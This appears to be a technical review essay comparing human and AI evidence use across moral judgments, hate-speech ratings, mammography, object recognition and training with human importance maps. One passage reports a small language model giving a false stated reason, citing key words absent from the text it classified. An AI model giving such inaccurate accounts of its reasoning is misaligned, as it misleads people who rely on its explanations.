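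A model can easily fail at least one of 50 categories, so 12 out of 13 is less damning than it sounds. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each category would fail at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, the same as 12 out of 13. The six commercial models together had only seven failures of this kind in 300 chances (50 categories each).

Many of the failures could also be noise. If R is the set of people's weights and C is the model's, then

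squared error = (|R|² + |C|² − 2 R·C) / 6

When the two directions are unrelated or opposed, R·C is zero or negative, so the last term can't reduce the error. The error can then be small only if R and C are both small. So the moral dimensions predicted little about either side's ratings in those categories, and the direction of such small weights could easily come from chance. The moral scores are also rough, and Chun describes them as a semantic probe, not a psychological scale.

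More generally, models' ratings were closest to people's when their weights were similar in both direction and strength. The 12-out-of-13 figure shows that the median can be good even when one category is bad, but it is poor evidence that these models usually rely on different moral considerations from people.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found both strong agreement and a clear difference using comments from the same collection. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each comment came with ten questions, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for violence. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers:

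log(chance of answer k / chance of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before raters say yes to that question, α is how reluctant the individual rater is, and τ is the extra threshold for answer k. Fitting the formula separately to people and models gives each group its own scale.

The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.916). But relative to the milder questions, a comment had to be much more extreme for the models than for people before they labeled it as dehumanizing a group or calling for violence or genocide. Relative to the other questions, the models labeled comments as hate speech more readily than people did. A person and a model could therefore both label a comment as hate speech, while only the person also labeled it as dehumanizing. As with the duty cases, this difference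 is in how they describe the case, and does not show which properties led to the overall judgment.

### One formula for people and models

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, fitted the same formula to people and to models, which avoids the problem of comparing profiles from different methods. They used a survey of how 4,307 Americans divided a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They then described each respondent to five models by age, sex, race, education and income, and asked how such a person would divide a typical day. In the formula, each activity's share of the day depends on a weighted sum of the person's characteristics:

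share of activity j = (θⱼ · X) / (sum of θₖ · X over all activities)

X is the list of characteristics and θⱼ is the list of weights for activity j. Qi and colleagues set the weights for "other" to zero as a reference point. (Taken literally, that would leave no time at all for other activities, so the formula they fitted must have been slightly different.)

Claude 3.7's weights were the most similar to people's, with a cosine of 0.78 for work and an average deviation of 0.094 across all activities. DeepSeek-V3's cosine was 0.42 for leisure but negative for work and sleep. Qwen-2.5's weights were the least similar, with negative cosines for all three activities, which would mean they tend to point in the opposite direction from people's.

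However, those negative values depend on very few people. Only about 8 of the respondents were Pacific Islanders and about 34 were Native American. Qi and colleagues left both groups out of their main charts because the estimates were too uncertain, but the published cosines include them. Calculating the cosines for work from the published weights, with and without the two groups, gives very different results:

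| Model | Cosine for work | Without the two smallest groups | Average deviation, all activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.126 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.189 |

Qwen goes from last place to second, and its cosines for leisure and sleep become positive, at 0.69 and 0.16. The average deviations have the same weakness, since the two groups account for 42% of the total.

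Some differences involve much larger groups. More than half of the respondents lived with a spouse, and they spent less time on work, relative to other activities, than single people did (a weight of −0.236). GPT-4o's weight was slightly positive (0.046). The uncertainty in both estimates is far too small to explain this gap.

But the human weights describe how schedules differ between groups of people, and the models' weights describe how schedules differ in the models' predictions. These aren't reasons in the ordinary sense, since nobody decides how long to work by considering their own race. A model with the wrong weights makes wrong predictions about how married people live, which matters if researchers want to use it to simulate a population. That is little evidence of whether a model and a person would weigh the same evidence differently. The study also can't compare the weights with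 agreement on labels, because it measures shares of time rather than sorting anything into classes.

### Newer models and weaker evidence

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) infers weights for price and quality, two features that people consider when they shop. All ten models in the study, including the recent GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, preferred lower prices and higher quality. These preferences alone could produce a lot of agreement with people, since weights with the right signs often predict nearly as well as the best weights.

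The differences appeared when the context changed, for example when the prompt suggested buying something for pleasure instead of practical use. Such cues change how much price and quality matter to people, but no type of cue had a humanlike effect on more than six of the ten models, and one type had it on none. One cue made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality but made Qwen 8B more sensitive to both. A model may therefore weigh price and quality much as people do in one setting but not in another.

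More capable models are not necessarily closer to people in how they weigh moral values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, compared with people, most models give more weight to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Among each company's models, the larger and more capable ones differed more from people.

*Listening Between the Lines* (Gupta, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides weak evidence for the common idea that people respond to meaning and models to surface features. Llama-3-8B, a small model, classified podcast passages by whether they presented their subject as a social, health, legal, financial, security or moral matter, and an expert corrected its answers. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the expert's labels and the model's from features of the text. Sentiment and toxicity mattered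 more for predicting the expert's labels, while counts of different parts of speech mattered more for predicting the model's.

The classifiers used only 270 passages, all of which the model had labeled wrongly, so the comparison of weights covers only cases where the expert and the model disagreed. The classifiers were also right only 30% to 60% of the time, so they are poor descriptions of how either the expert or the model decided.

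In one example from the study, the model's stated reason was false. It classified a passage about reviving neglected crops as legal and gave "law", "regulation" and "court" as the key phrases, though none of those words was in the passage.

### Stated reasons and inferred weights together

The evidence about stated reasons is fairly consistent. Models cite many of the same considerations as people, but in different proportions and with less variety, even when the verdicts match. In the moral cases, a person and a model differed only a little more than two people did.

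The evidence about inferred weights is more mixed:

| Study | Did the answers match? | Stated reasons | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machidon and colleagues | Mostly | Different mix | Not measured |
| Russo and colleagues | Mostly, where people agreed | Same main values, narrower range | Not measured |
| Loru and colleagues | With experts, mostly; with the 50 people, often not | Different criteria from the 50 people | Only hints, from errors |
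| Chun | Varied by model and category | Not compared | Similar in the median category for 13 of 40 models |
| Qi and colleagues | No classes to match | Not compared | Different, but uncertain for small groups |

None of these studies shows that a model and a person gave the same answers because of different features. This is partly because a regression on matching labels can't reveal such a difference. If a researcher keeps only the cases where both gave the same label, the regression weights for the model and the person will be identical, because both regressions have the same inputs and outputs. The weights can differ only if the researcher uses finer ratings or includes cases where the labels differ.

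A convincing study would therefore need ordinary cases, to establish that the person and the model usually agree, and cases that separate the features that normally go together. For the duty cases, researchers could remove the wrongdoing from each excuse while keeping the excuse just as irrelevant, as in the version of the toll-booth case where the driver borrowed the car. If people still rejected those excuses but models began to accept them, the wrongdoing must have counted for more in the models' original verdicts than in people's. If both kept rejecting them, the models' preference for "morally wrong" would look more like a difference in how they describe a bad excuse.

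## When an image model uses evidence people ignore, is that a fault?

It isn't necessarily a fault when an image model uses evidence people ignore. The model may have found a shortcut, or it may have found a real sign of the answer that people can't see. The difference from people doesn't show which. The difference itself is easier to establish with images, because researchers can remove one kind of information from a picture and see whose answers get worse.

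### Fine detail in mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) applied this method to breast-cancer screening in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. Ten radiologists and five neural networks judged the same 720 exams at nine levels of sharpness, from the original to a heavy blur. Blurring removes fine detail, such as thin lines and crisp edges, and leaves the broad shapes. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level, because they might remember an exam they had already seen at another level. The networks judged every exam at every level.

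To separate the effect of blur from everything else, the researchers fitted this model to the answers:

chance of calling a breast malignant = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, b is the baseline for that type of lesion, μ is how suspicious the case looks, and ν is the reader's tendency to see cancer in such lesions. γ is the effect of blur, with a separate value for each type of lesion and level of blur. If γ falls well below zero for the networks but not for the radiologists, the networks depend on detail that radiologists can do without.

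For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blur made the networks less confident and worse at telling malignant breasts from the rest, but it had almost no effect on the radiologists. For microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, blur impaired both the networks and the radiologists. That result doesn't settle whether they use the same evidence, because both may need fine detail but rely on different details.

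Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. When the researchers blurred everything outside those regions, the networks did about as badly on soft-tissue lesions as when they blurred the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions hurt performance less. Much of the detail the networks relied on was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

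Pooling the two types of lesion would have hidden these differences. Suppose blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 40 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft-tissue lesions, while it lowers the networks' accuracy by 20 points on both. With equal numbers of each lesion, radiologists and networks both lose 20 points on average, so they seem to use the same evidence. When Makino and colleagues pooled their real data, radiologists and networks did look similarly sensitive to blur. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

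The study has little data on the cases that matter most. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant, and only about 30 of those had soft-tissue lesions. Ten radiologists each read these lesions, spread across nine levels of blur. That gives about 33 readings per level, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the radiologists.

The networks had also not been trained on blurred mammograms, so the researchers trained new ones on blurred images. On microcalcifications, the new networks still did worse as the blur increased, which suggests that they need information in the fine detail. On soft-tissue lesions, they separated malignant breasts from the rest about as well as networks trained on sharp images. For these lesions, the original networks relied on detail they did not need, much as a model can rely on either of two correlated columns in a table. That detail seems to have added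 little or no accuracy, and relying on it left the networks vulnerable to blur, which can occur when a patient moves.

### Do models and people fail on the same pictures?

Another way to test whether models and people use different evidence is to make pictures harder to recognize and compare the mistakes each makes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) did this for 31 models, using existing data on people naming everyday objects in distorted photographs. The 14 sets of images had distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast.

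A given amount of blur has no natural equivalent in noise, so the researchers ranked distortions by how much they hurt people:

difficulty score = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) / standard deviation without

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). Without distortion, people's logits averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70% would have a logit of 0.85 and a score of (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.6. The scores fell into four groups, and the researchers left the hardest group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing.

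The researchers compared mistakes using *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa computed on whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose a person names 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a model names 90. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 72 pictures and both wrong on 2, for a total of 74 matches. If they actually match on 82, error consistency is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31.

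People matched one another better than almost any model matched them, and no model came close to the human level overall. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, matched people most consistently. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up from small patches of the image, came closer to people than vision transformers did when the distortion was mild. Under severe distortion, vision transformers came closer, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may do better under mild distortion because texture and shape usually still go together in the photo, so a network that relies on texture can match people who rely on shape.

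They conclude that people share more visual features with one another than with models. That is probably right, but the gap also reflects a difference in accuracy. In the example above, even if the person also misclassified all 10 pictures the model got wrong, error consistency would be only 0.62, whereas two people who each got 80 right could reach 1.

Human eyesight explains another part of the gap. The people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, when the eye and early visual processing pass on little fine detail. In February 2026, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the pictures before showing them to a vision-language model:

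| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half the gap without any retraining. Some of the improvement may come from the model's accuracy falling to the human level, which raises the maximum possible consistency. But the six-point drop in accuracy shows that the fine detail was helping the model name objects correctly.

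Limited eyesight is less likely to explain the mammogram results. The radiologists could zoom in and chose their own equipment, and five of the eight levels of blur were strong enough for radiologists to see. Apparently they could have noticed the missing detail but didn't need it.

### Predictive features that people don't learn

People sometimes fail to use a visible feature even when it always predicts the category. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and a convolutional network to sort invented figures into five categories. The figures consisted of colored patches grouped into segments. The overall shape and a second feature, such as the color of one segment, each identified the category. The researchers then tested each feature separately.

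When the second feature was the position of a patch, the color of a segment or the size of the patches, people relied on shape and performed at chance (20%) without it. They did the same when only 80% of the training figures included shape and all of them included the second feature. In that case, the network switched almost completely to the second feature, which was more reliable.

Removing shape altogether didn't solve the problem:

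| Only useful feature | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Color of the whole figure | 99% |
| Size of the patches | 52% |
| Color of one segment | 21% |
| Position and color of one patch | 17% |

The network learned all four. The researchers then told new participants which feature to use, gave them three seconds per figure instead of one, and offered a larger bonus. People still scored at chance on the segment and the single patch. Malhotra and colleagues think the task demands too much of working memory, because people have to compare several colors or positions with those in earlier figures. Whatever the cause, people's failure to use a feature is poor evidence that it is uninformative.

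Evidence that people rank low can even help other people identify an object. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided 300 photographs into 50 segments each. Online workers picked the segments that helped them identify a named object, and SHAP ranked the segments for each of three networks. Other workers then tried to guess the object as they saw one segment at a time, ordered either by the first group's choices or by one of the three SHAP rankings.

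Within five segments, workers recognized 62 objects using the order from the Inception-ResNet-V2 network and 33 using the human order. They recognized only 21 and 16 using the orders from the other two networks. But by the end of the game, all three networks' orders had led to more correct guesses than the human order.

The networks often gave more weight to context. For a picture of women in kimonos, people chose the kimonos, while the networks also chose faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may use more context than they mark. If so, the order people gave was partly a poor record of the evidence they used. The workers who chose the segments also weren't trying to help anyone guess. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using people's marks as a standard than against people's eyesight.

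### Are newer models closer to people?

Recent studies differ on whether newer vision models use more humanlike evidence, partly because the studies measure different things. Linsley, Feng and Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (April 2025) that once models passed a certain level of accuracy, their importance maps became less like people's, as the models began to use backgrounds and even watermarks.

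*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, September 2025) challenges an influential experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to go by shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. More basically, a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a person or network depends on either one.

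Researchers removed one cue at a time from pictures. Smoothing away texture left an older network, ResNet-50, with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys local shape, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%. On the same test, ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and a newer design kept 65%. Vision-language models were the most like people.

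People and vision models still differ substantially in the errors they make. *LAION-C* (June 2025) reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various families of vision models. The gap may be largest in the early stages of vision. *MAME* (March 2025) found that people and models matched on high-level image features but not in low-level processing, which fits the results on blur.

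*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, July 2026) includes the most recent models in any of these comparisons, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The researchers covered a third of each picture at a time and measured how much this changed the descriptions that people and models gave. Among models released since 2017, newer ones depended on different regions from people less often for film scenes with complex social behavior, but not for simpler photographs. Other kinds of error, such as missing or inventing objects, had almost disappeared. The count of mismatches is rough because the researchers compared only three regions per picture, and a correlation across three values is very unstable.

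Newer models have therefore probably become more like people in the broad cues they need, but not reliably in the regions or details they use. None of these studies compared current models with doctors on medical images, where the difference matters more.

### Reasons to treat the difference as a fault

Evidence that people ignore is often a shortcut, like doctors' ink marks in skin-cancer photographs. Makino and colleagues note that relying on such marks raised one approved classifier's false-positive rate by 40% in an outside test. They also mention a pneumonia classifier that exploited differences between hospitals in how common the disease was. A model that can recognize the hospital from the image can improve its guesses without finding any sign of pneumonia. Radiologists are less prone to such mistakes because the features they learn to look for usually indicate disease for a physiological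 reason.

A shortcut can also work well until conditions change. The convolutional networks matched people fairly well on mildly distorted photographs, but on severely distorted ones their errors were almost unrelated to people's. A hospital that had tested such a network only on clear images would have had no warning of this change. Human performance usually declined more gradually and more evenly across distortions.

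Relying on a real sign of disease can still be a problem if people can't see the sign. Suppose a network flags a woman for more tests because of a faint texture in a part of the breast that looks normal to a radiologist. The radiologist can't confirm or dismiss the finding by looking, and the woman can't ask a second doctor to check it. If the network is wrong, the people best placed to catch the error have no evidence to judge it by.

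### Reasons not to

People miss real signals, which weakens these arguments for treating human evidence as a safe standard. In the feature-blindness experiments, a model trained to ignore the single patch would have lost a clue that identified the category every time. Linsley and colleagues criticize unhumanlike strategies in models of the brain, but they say these strategies may be highly valuable in biomedical imaging.

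There is also no single human profile to match, so the standard depends on who is on the panel, as it did with the news summaries. When whole-figure color and shape were equally reliable, 12 of Malhotra and colleagues' 25 participants relied on shape and 13 on color. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (September 2021), Daube, Xu and colleagues had 14 people rate how much computer-generated faces resembled four colleagues. The best models predicted a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did, so each person had consistent habits of their own. Radiologists vary too. *MammoSeek* (November 2026) cites a finding that only 59% of them reach the recommended rate of abnormal readings, although that could reflect different thresholds as well as different evidence.

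A model that matches people may also copy their mistakes, which is a serious drawback in a second reader. Suppose a radiologist and a model each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, the model adds nothing, but if their errors are unrelated, both miss only 4. The number both miss is 4 + 16 × error consistency, which gives about 11 at 0.43, the human level from the object photographs, and about 8 at 0.28. Calling back everyone flagged by either reader would also cause more false alarms, but a model that misses different cancers than the radiologist is more useful for finding them.

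### Testing the evidence itself

The case against using evidence that people ignore is strong when the evidence is a shortcut and much weaker when it is a real sign, so it makes sense to find out which it is. The basic test is whether the feature still predicts the label at a new site, with other equipment, or after an intervention.

Overall accuracy at a new hospital is a useful start. According to *Topological Conditioning for Mammography Models via a Stable Wavelet-Persistence Vectorization* (2025), from December 2025, McKinney and colleagues showed that a mammography system trained on British data also worked on American data. But a good overall result can hide one bad feature among many good ones. To isolate a feature, researchers can train one model with it and another without it, then test both at each site. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

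| | Old site, with feature | Old site, without | New site, with feature | New site, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real sign** | 90% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| **Shortcut** | 90% | 84% | 75% | 83% |

The two features look equally valuable at the old site, where each adds six points. At the new site, the real sign still adds six, but the shortcut subtracts eight. The second model must be trained without the feature from the start, as Makino and colleagues' retrained networks were, because altered pictures can disrupt a model's predictions, just as missing words can.

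The fine detail outside the suspicious regions might come from the breast tissue or from the X-ray machine. Imaging the same patients on two machines would help to show which, because the tissue stays the same. If the model fails on one machine, the detail could still be a real sign, because a coarser machine may not record it.

Some shortcuts would pass both tests. If doctors everywhere draw on suspicious moles, ink predicts cancer at every hospital and with every camera. Having doctors mark moles at random would expose the shortcut, because ink would then no longer predict cancer. Editing the ink out of a photograph would show that the model uses ink, but not that ink is a shortcut, because removing a real sign of cancer would change the model's answer too. The intervention has to be made in the world, where it would break the link between the feature and the disease if that link isn't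 causal.

By these standards, the soft-tissue result is a minor fault. The networks could learn to work without the fine detail and lose little accuracy, and depending on it made them fragile. But all the exams came from one institution, so the study can't show whether the detail would still be predictive elsewhere. If a feature did add accuracy and passed all three tests, rejecting it because radiologists don't use it would mean missing cancers. Patients would still not get a reason that a doctor could check by eye, so the hospital would have to keep checking the model's predictions against biopsies and repeat the tests whenever it changed its imaging machines.

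## Does training toward human importance cost accuracy?

A model trained toward human importance usually loses little accuracy, and it can gain accuracy if it would otherwise have relied on a shortcut. It is less certain that the human judgments cause these gains, because in one well-known case random numbers worked just as well.

*Importance supervision* is training that uses human importance annotations as well as labels. For the essays, the model would learn from the correct pass or fail grades and from the weight the teacher gives to argument, clarity and length.

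During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. Importance supervision adds a term to the loss:

loss = label error + λ × distance between the model's explanation and the human annotation

The number λ (lambda) sets how much matching the annotation counts relative to getting the labels right. When λ is zero, the model learns from labels alone.

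### What the change costs in the essay example

When the features correlate at 0.6, the teacher and the model agree on 84% of essays. Whether the model loses accuracy by adopting the teacher's weights depends on the true rule, meaning the one that determines which essays deserve to pass. Suppose the true rule weights all three features equally. The earlier formula then gives the teacher's accuracy:

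- Teacher's weights with the true weights: 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.733
- True weights with themselves: 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.733
- Teacher's weights with themselves: 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.784
- r = 0.733 / √(0.733 × 0.784) = 0.967
- accuracy = 1 − 0.257 / 3.142 = 0.918

The model is also right about 92% of the time, because its weights are the teacher's in reverse order. It could switch to the teacher's weights for free. Other true rules give different results:

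| True weights (argument, clarity, length) | Model keeps its weights | Model moves halfway | Model adopts the teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 84% | 92% | 100% |

If the true weights on argument and length are equal, moving the model's weights halfway to the teacher's gives better accuracy than leaving them unchanged or matching the teacher's fully, because the teacher's weight on argument is too high and the model's weight on length is too high. If the model's original weights are the true ones, adopting the teacher's lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points.

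The size of λ determines whether training lowers accuracy in this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the label error be the share of essays the model gets wrong, and let the distance be total variation, which is 0.5 between the teacher and the model. If the model's weights are the true ones, keeping them gives a loss of 0 + 0.5λ, while adopting the teacher's gives 0.16 + 0. Training would therefore favor the teacher's weights once λ rose above about a third.

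A model with plenty of representative data would normally learn the true rule from the labels, so importance supervision can raise accuracy mainly when something prevents this, such as a lack of examples or a shortcut in the training data. Suppose the teacher's weights are the true ones and students start padding their essays until length no longer correlates with the other two features. A model that kept its own weights would drop from 84% to 70% accuracy, while one that had adopted the teacher's would stay at 100%.

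### Ways to write the explanation term

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize a model for being sensitive to features that a person has marked as irrelevant:

explanation term = sum over all cases and features of (A × ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)²

A is 1 if a person marked the feature as irrelevant to that case and 0 otherwise, x is the feature's value, and Σ log ŷ is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the classes. The term is small if changing the marked features barely changes the output. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the case is clear, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

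In the essay example, if a person marked length as irrelevant, the penalty would push its weight from 0.6 toward zero. The target couldn't be the teacher's weight of 0.1, because a person can only mark a feature or leave it unmarked.

Penalizing input gradients slows training because it requires second derivatives. Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Here the loss already contains a derivative, the input gradient, so the program must also calculate how that gradient changes with each weight. For example, if a model has one feature x, one weight θ and a score of θx, its input gradient is θ. If the penalty is the square of that gradient, θ², its slope with respect to θ is 2θ × ∂²(θx)/∂x∂θ, or 2θ × 1. In a neural network, the program works backwards from the output to get the input gradients, then backwards again through that calculation to update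 the weights.

Other methods try to match a whole map of human importance. The *neural harmonizer*, from *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compares an image network's gradients with maps from the ClickMe game in four steps:

1. It shrinks both maps to several sizes. On the smaller maps neighboring pixels merge, so a near miss counts for less than a complete miss.
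2. It rescales every map to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that only the pattern matters.
3. It sets below-average values to zero, which limits the comparison to the areas that matter most.
4. It adds up the distances between the human and network maps at every size and multiplies the total by λ.

For text, researchers often supervise attention instead. This needs no second derivatives, because the model calculates its attention weights while computing its output. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, penalize the average squared gap between each word's share of attention and its human mark. The mark is 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted the word and 0 if not.

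One difficulty is that attention weights sum to one, so five highlighted words can't each have a weight of 1. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, could not get direct supervision of the attention weights to work. They instead supervised a separate score between 0 and 1 for each word, taken from the same calculation as the attention. *Less Is Moral* (2026) trains a small selector to predict which words people would highlight, then uses those predictions to guide how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text.

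Developers can also train on inputs cut down to the marked features. The simplest version adds highlighted passages to the training data as extra texts. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, have a network process each image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the marked area removed. They then train a layer so that its output for the full image resembles its output for the marked area.

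The method alternates between reducing label error and improving the model's match with human importance. Training on the sum of the two terms instead can stall, since the label term may push a weight up while the explanation term pushes it down by the same amount.

### Known shortcuts and small datasets

The gradient penalty works well when people know exactly what the model should ignore. Ross and colleagues tested it on pictures of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on labels alone got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on digits without squares.

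The researchers got a similar result with tumor records to which they had added four flower measurements that matched the diagnosis. A network trained on labels alone averaged 92% accuracy when the test included the flower measurements and 81% when it didn't. A network trained with the penalty had almost the same accuracy either way.

Tao and Shokri object that developers who know about a shortcut would do better to remove it from the training data. That is easy when the shortcut is a gray square, but impossible when it is the length of an essay.

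Their own experiments are about small datasets. They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. The human marks covered the tip of the triangle or the arc of the circle. To check that the networks had learned this rule, they tested them on plain triangles and circles:

| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Matching the marked area |
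|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 62% | 77% |
| 100 | 62% | 61% | 81% |
| 500 | 76% | 80% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Matching the marked area beat labels alone by 19 points with 100 drawings and by 7 points with 1,000. The advantage disappeared when nine in ten of the 1,000 drawings belonged to one class. So the marks were most useful when there were too few labels to reveal the rule. The gradient penalty was little better than labels alone, and sometimes worse. Its success with the gray squares therefore doesn't mean it will help when there is no obvious shortcut to suppress.

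### Human maps and object recognition

The study that introduced the neural harmonizer first compared 84 networks with people. It scored alignment by taking the rank correlation between a network's map and the average ClickMe map of the same image, then dividing by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players. A network that scores 100% matches people as well as one half of the players matches the other.

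The most humanlike network, DenseNet121, was 38% aligned with people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, got 85.8% of ImageNet photographs right but was only 22% aligned, the same as BagNet33, which got 63% right. The researchers also tested a single average ClickMe map, which mostly marks the center, by using it for every photograph. Half of the networks matched people no better than that map did.

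The researchers then trained four networks with human maps, which they had for only some of the ImageNet photographs. For the rest, the networks learned from labels alone. The alignment of ViT, a vision transformer, rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. ResNet50 and VGG16 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's alignment improved greatly, but its accuracy improved only slightly.

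The change extended beyond the maps used in training. In another experiment, 199 people and the networks took a test like the earlier ClickMe one, spotting animals in partly hidden photographs. As the researchers revealed more of the important pixels, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose at a more human-like rate than the ordinary ViT's, although training had not aimed for this. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Fel (2024) calls the gain in accuracy surprising.

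These results show that the trade-off between accuracy and humanlike maps can be avoided, at least for these networks. None of the four was among the very best at the task, though, and the researchers did not harmonize very large models such as CLIP. They also say that the most accurate networks may partly owe their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, training such a network toward human maps could lower its score on ImageNet's own test photographs while making it more reliable elsewhere.

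The 4% gain may not all come from the maps, because the harmonized networks also had their own training settings. ResNet50 and VGG16 matched their published accuracy when the researchers trained them with these settings but without the maps, so the settings can't explain those two networks' gains. The settings could still explain part of ViT's gain.

### When random maps work as well

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model learned anything from the human annotations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this with models that answer questions about photographs. They used the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, if most bananas were yellow in the training questions and green in the test questions, a model that answered "yellow" without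 using the photograph would do well in training and badly in the test.

Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by training models to be more sensitive to the regions that people considered relevant. HINT makes the order of the model's gradients match the order of human importance. SCR penalizes a model if an irrelevant region affects the right answer more than a relevant one does. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with useless maps, and also tried both methods on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same:

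| Maps used in training | HINT, answers change | SCR, answers change | HINT, answers stay the same | SCR, answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Human, inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

Maps that pointed to the wrong regions helped as much as human ones when the common answers changed. The benefit therefore seems to come from *regularization*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra term interfered with learning, so the models relied less on the usual answer to each type of question. Their accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%.

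Shrestha and colleagues got the same benefit without any maps. On 1% of the training data, they pushed the model toward giving every possible answer, including the right one, a score of zero. This raised test accuracy to 48.9% where the common answers changed. Where the common answers stayed the same, accuracy was 62.6%, a smaller loss than with the human maps.

Training on human maps made the models somewhat more likely to rely on relevant regions, but it didn't improve their answers. When the common answers stayed the same, it lowered accuracy by about three points.

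Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such tests often require information the models don't have. Many of these models receive a list of objects detected by another program instead of the photograph itself. In the dataset they used, only 30% of the training questions had a list that contained everything needed to answer them. The usual way of turning human marks into importance scores also marks any object that overlaps the right area, relevant or not. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 were relevant.

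Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data, corrected the marks, and tested on questions for which the list was complete. These are the results where the common answers changed:

| Training | Original object lists | Corrected lists and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Attention supervision | 55.3% | 66.2% |

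With the original lists, the three methods barely changed accuracy. With the corrected lists, they added between 1.6 and 3.6 points, and VisFIS, which combines several such terms, added more. The corrected lists alone added 6.6 points, more than any of the three methods.

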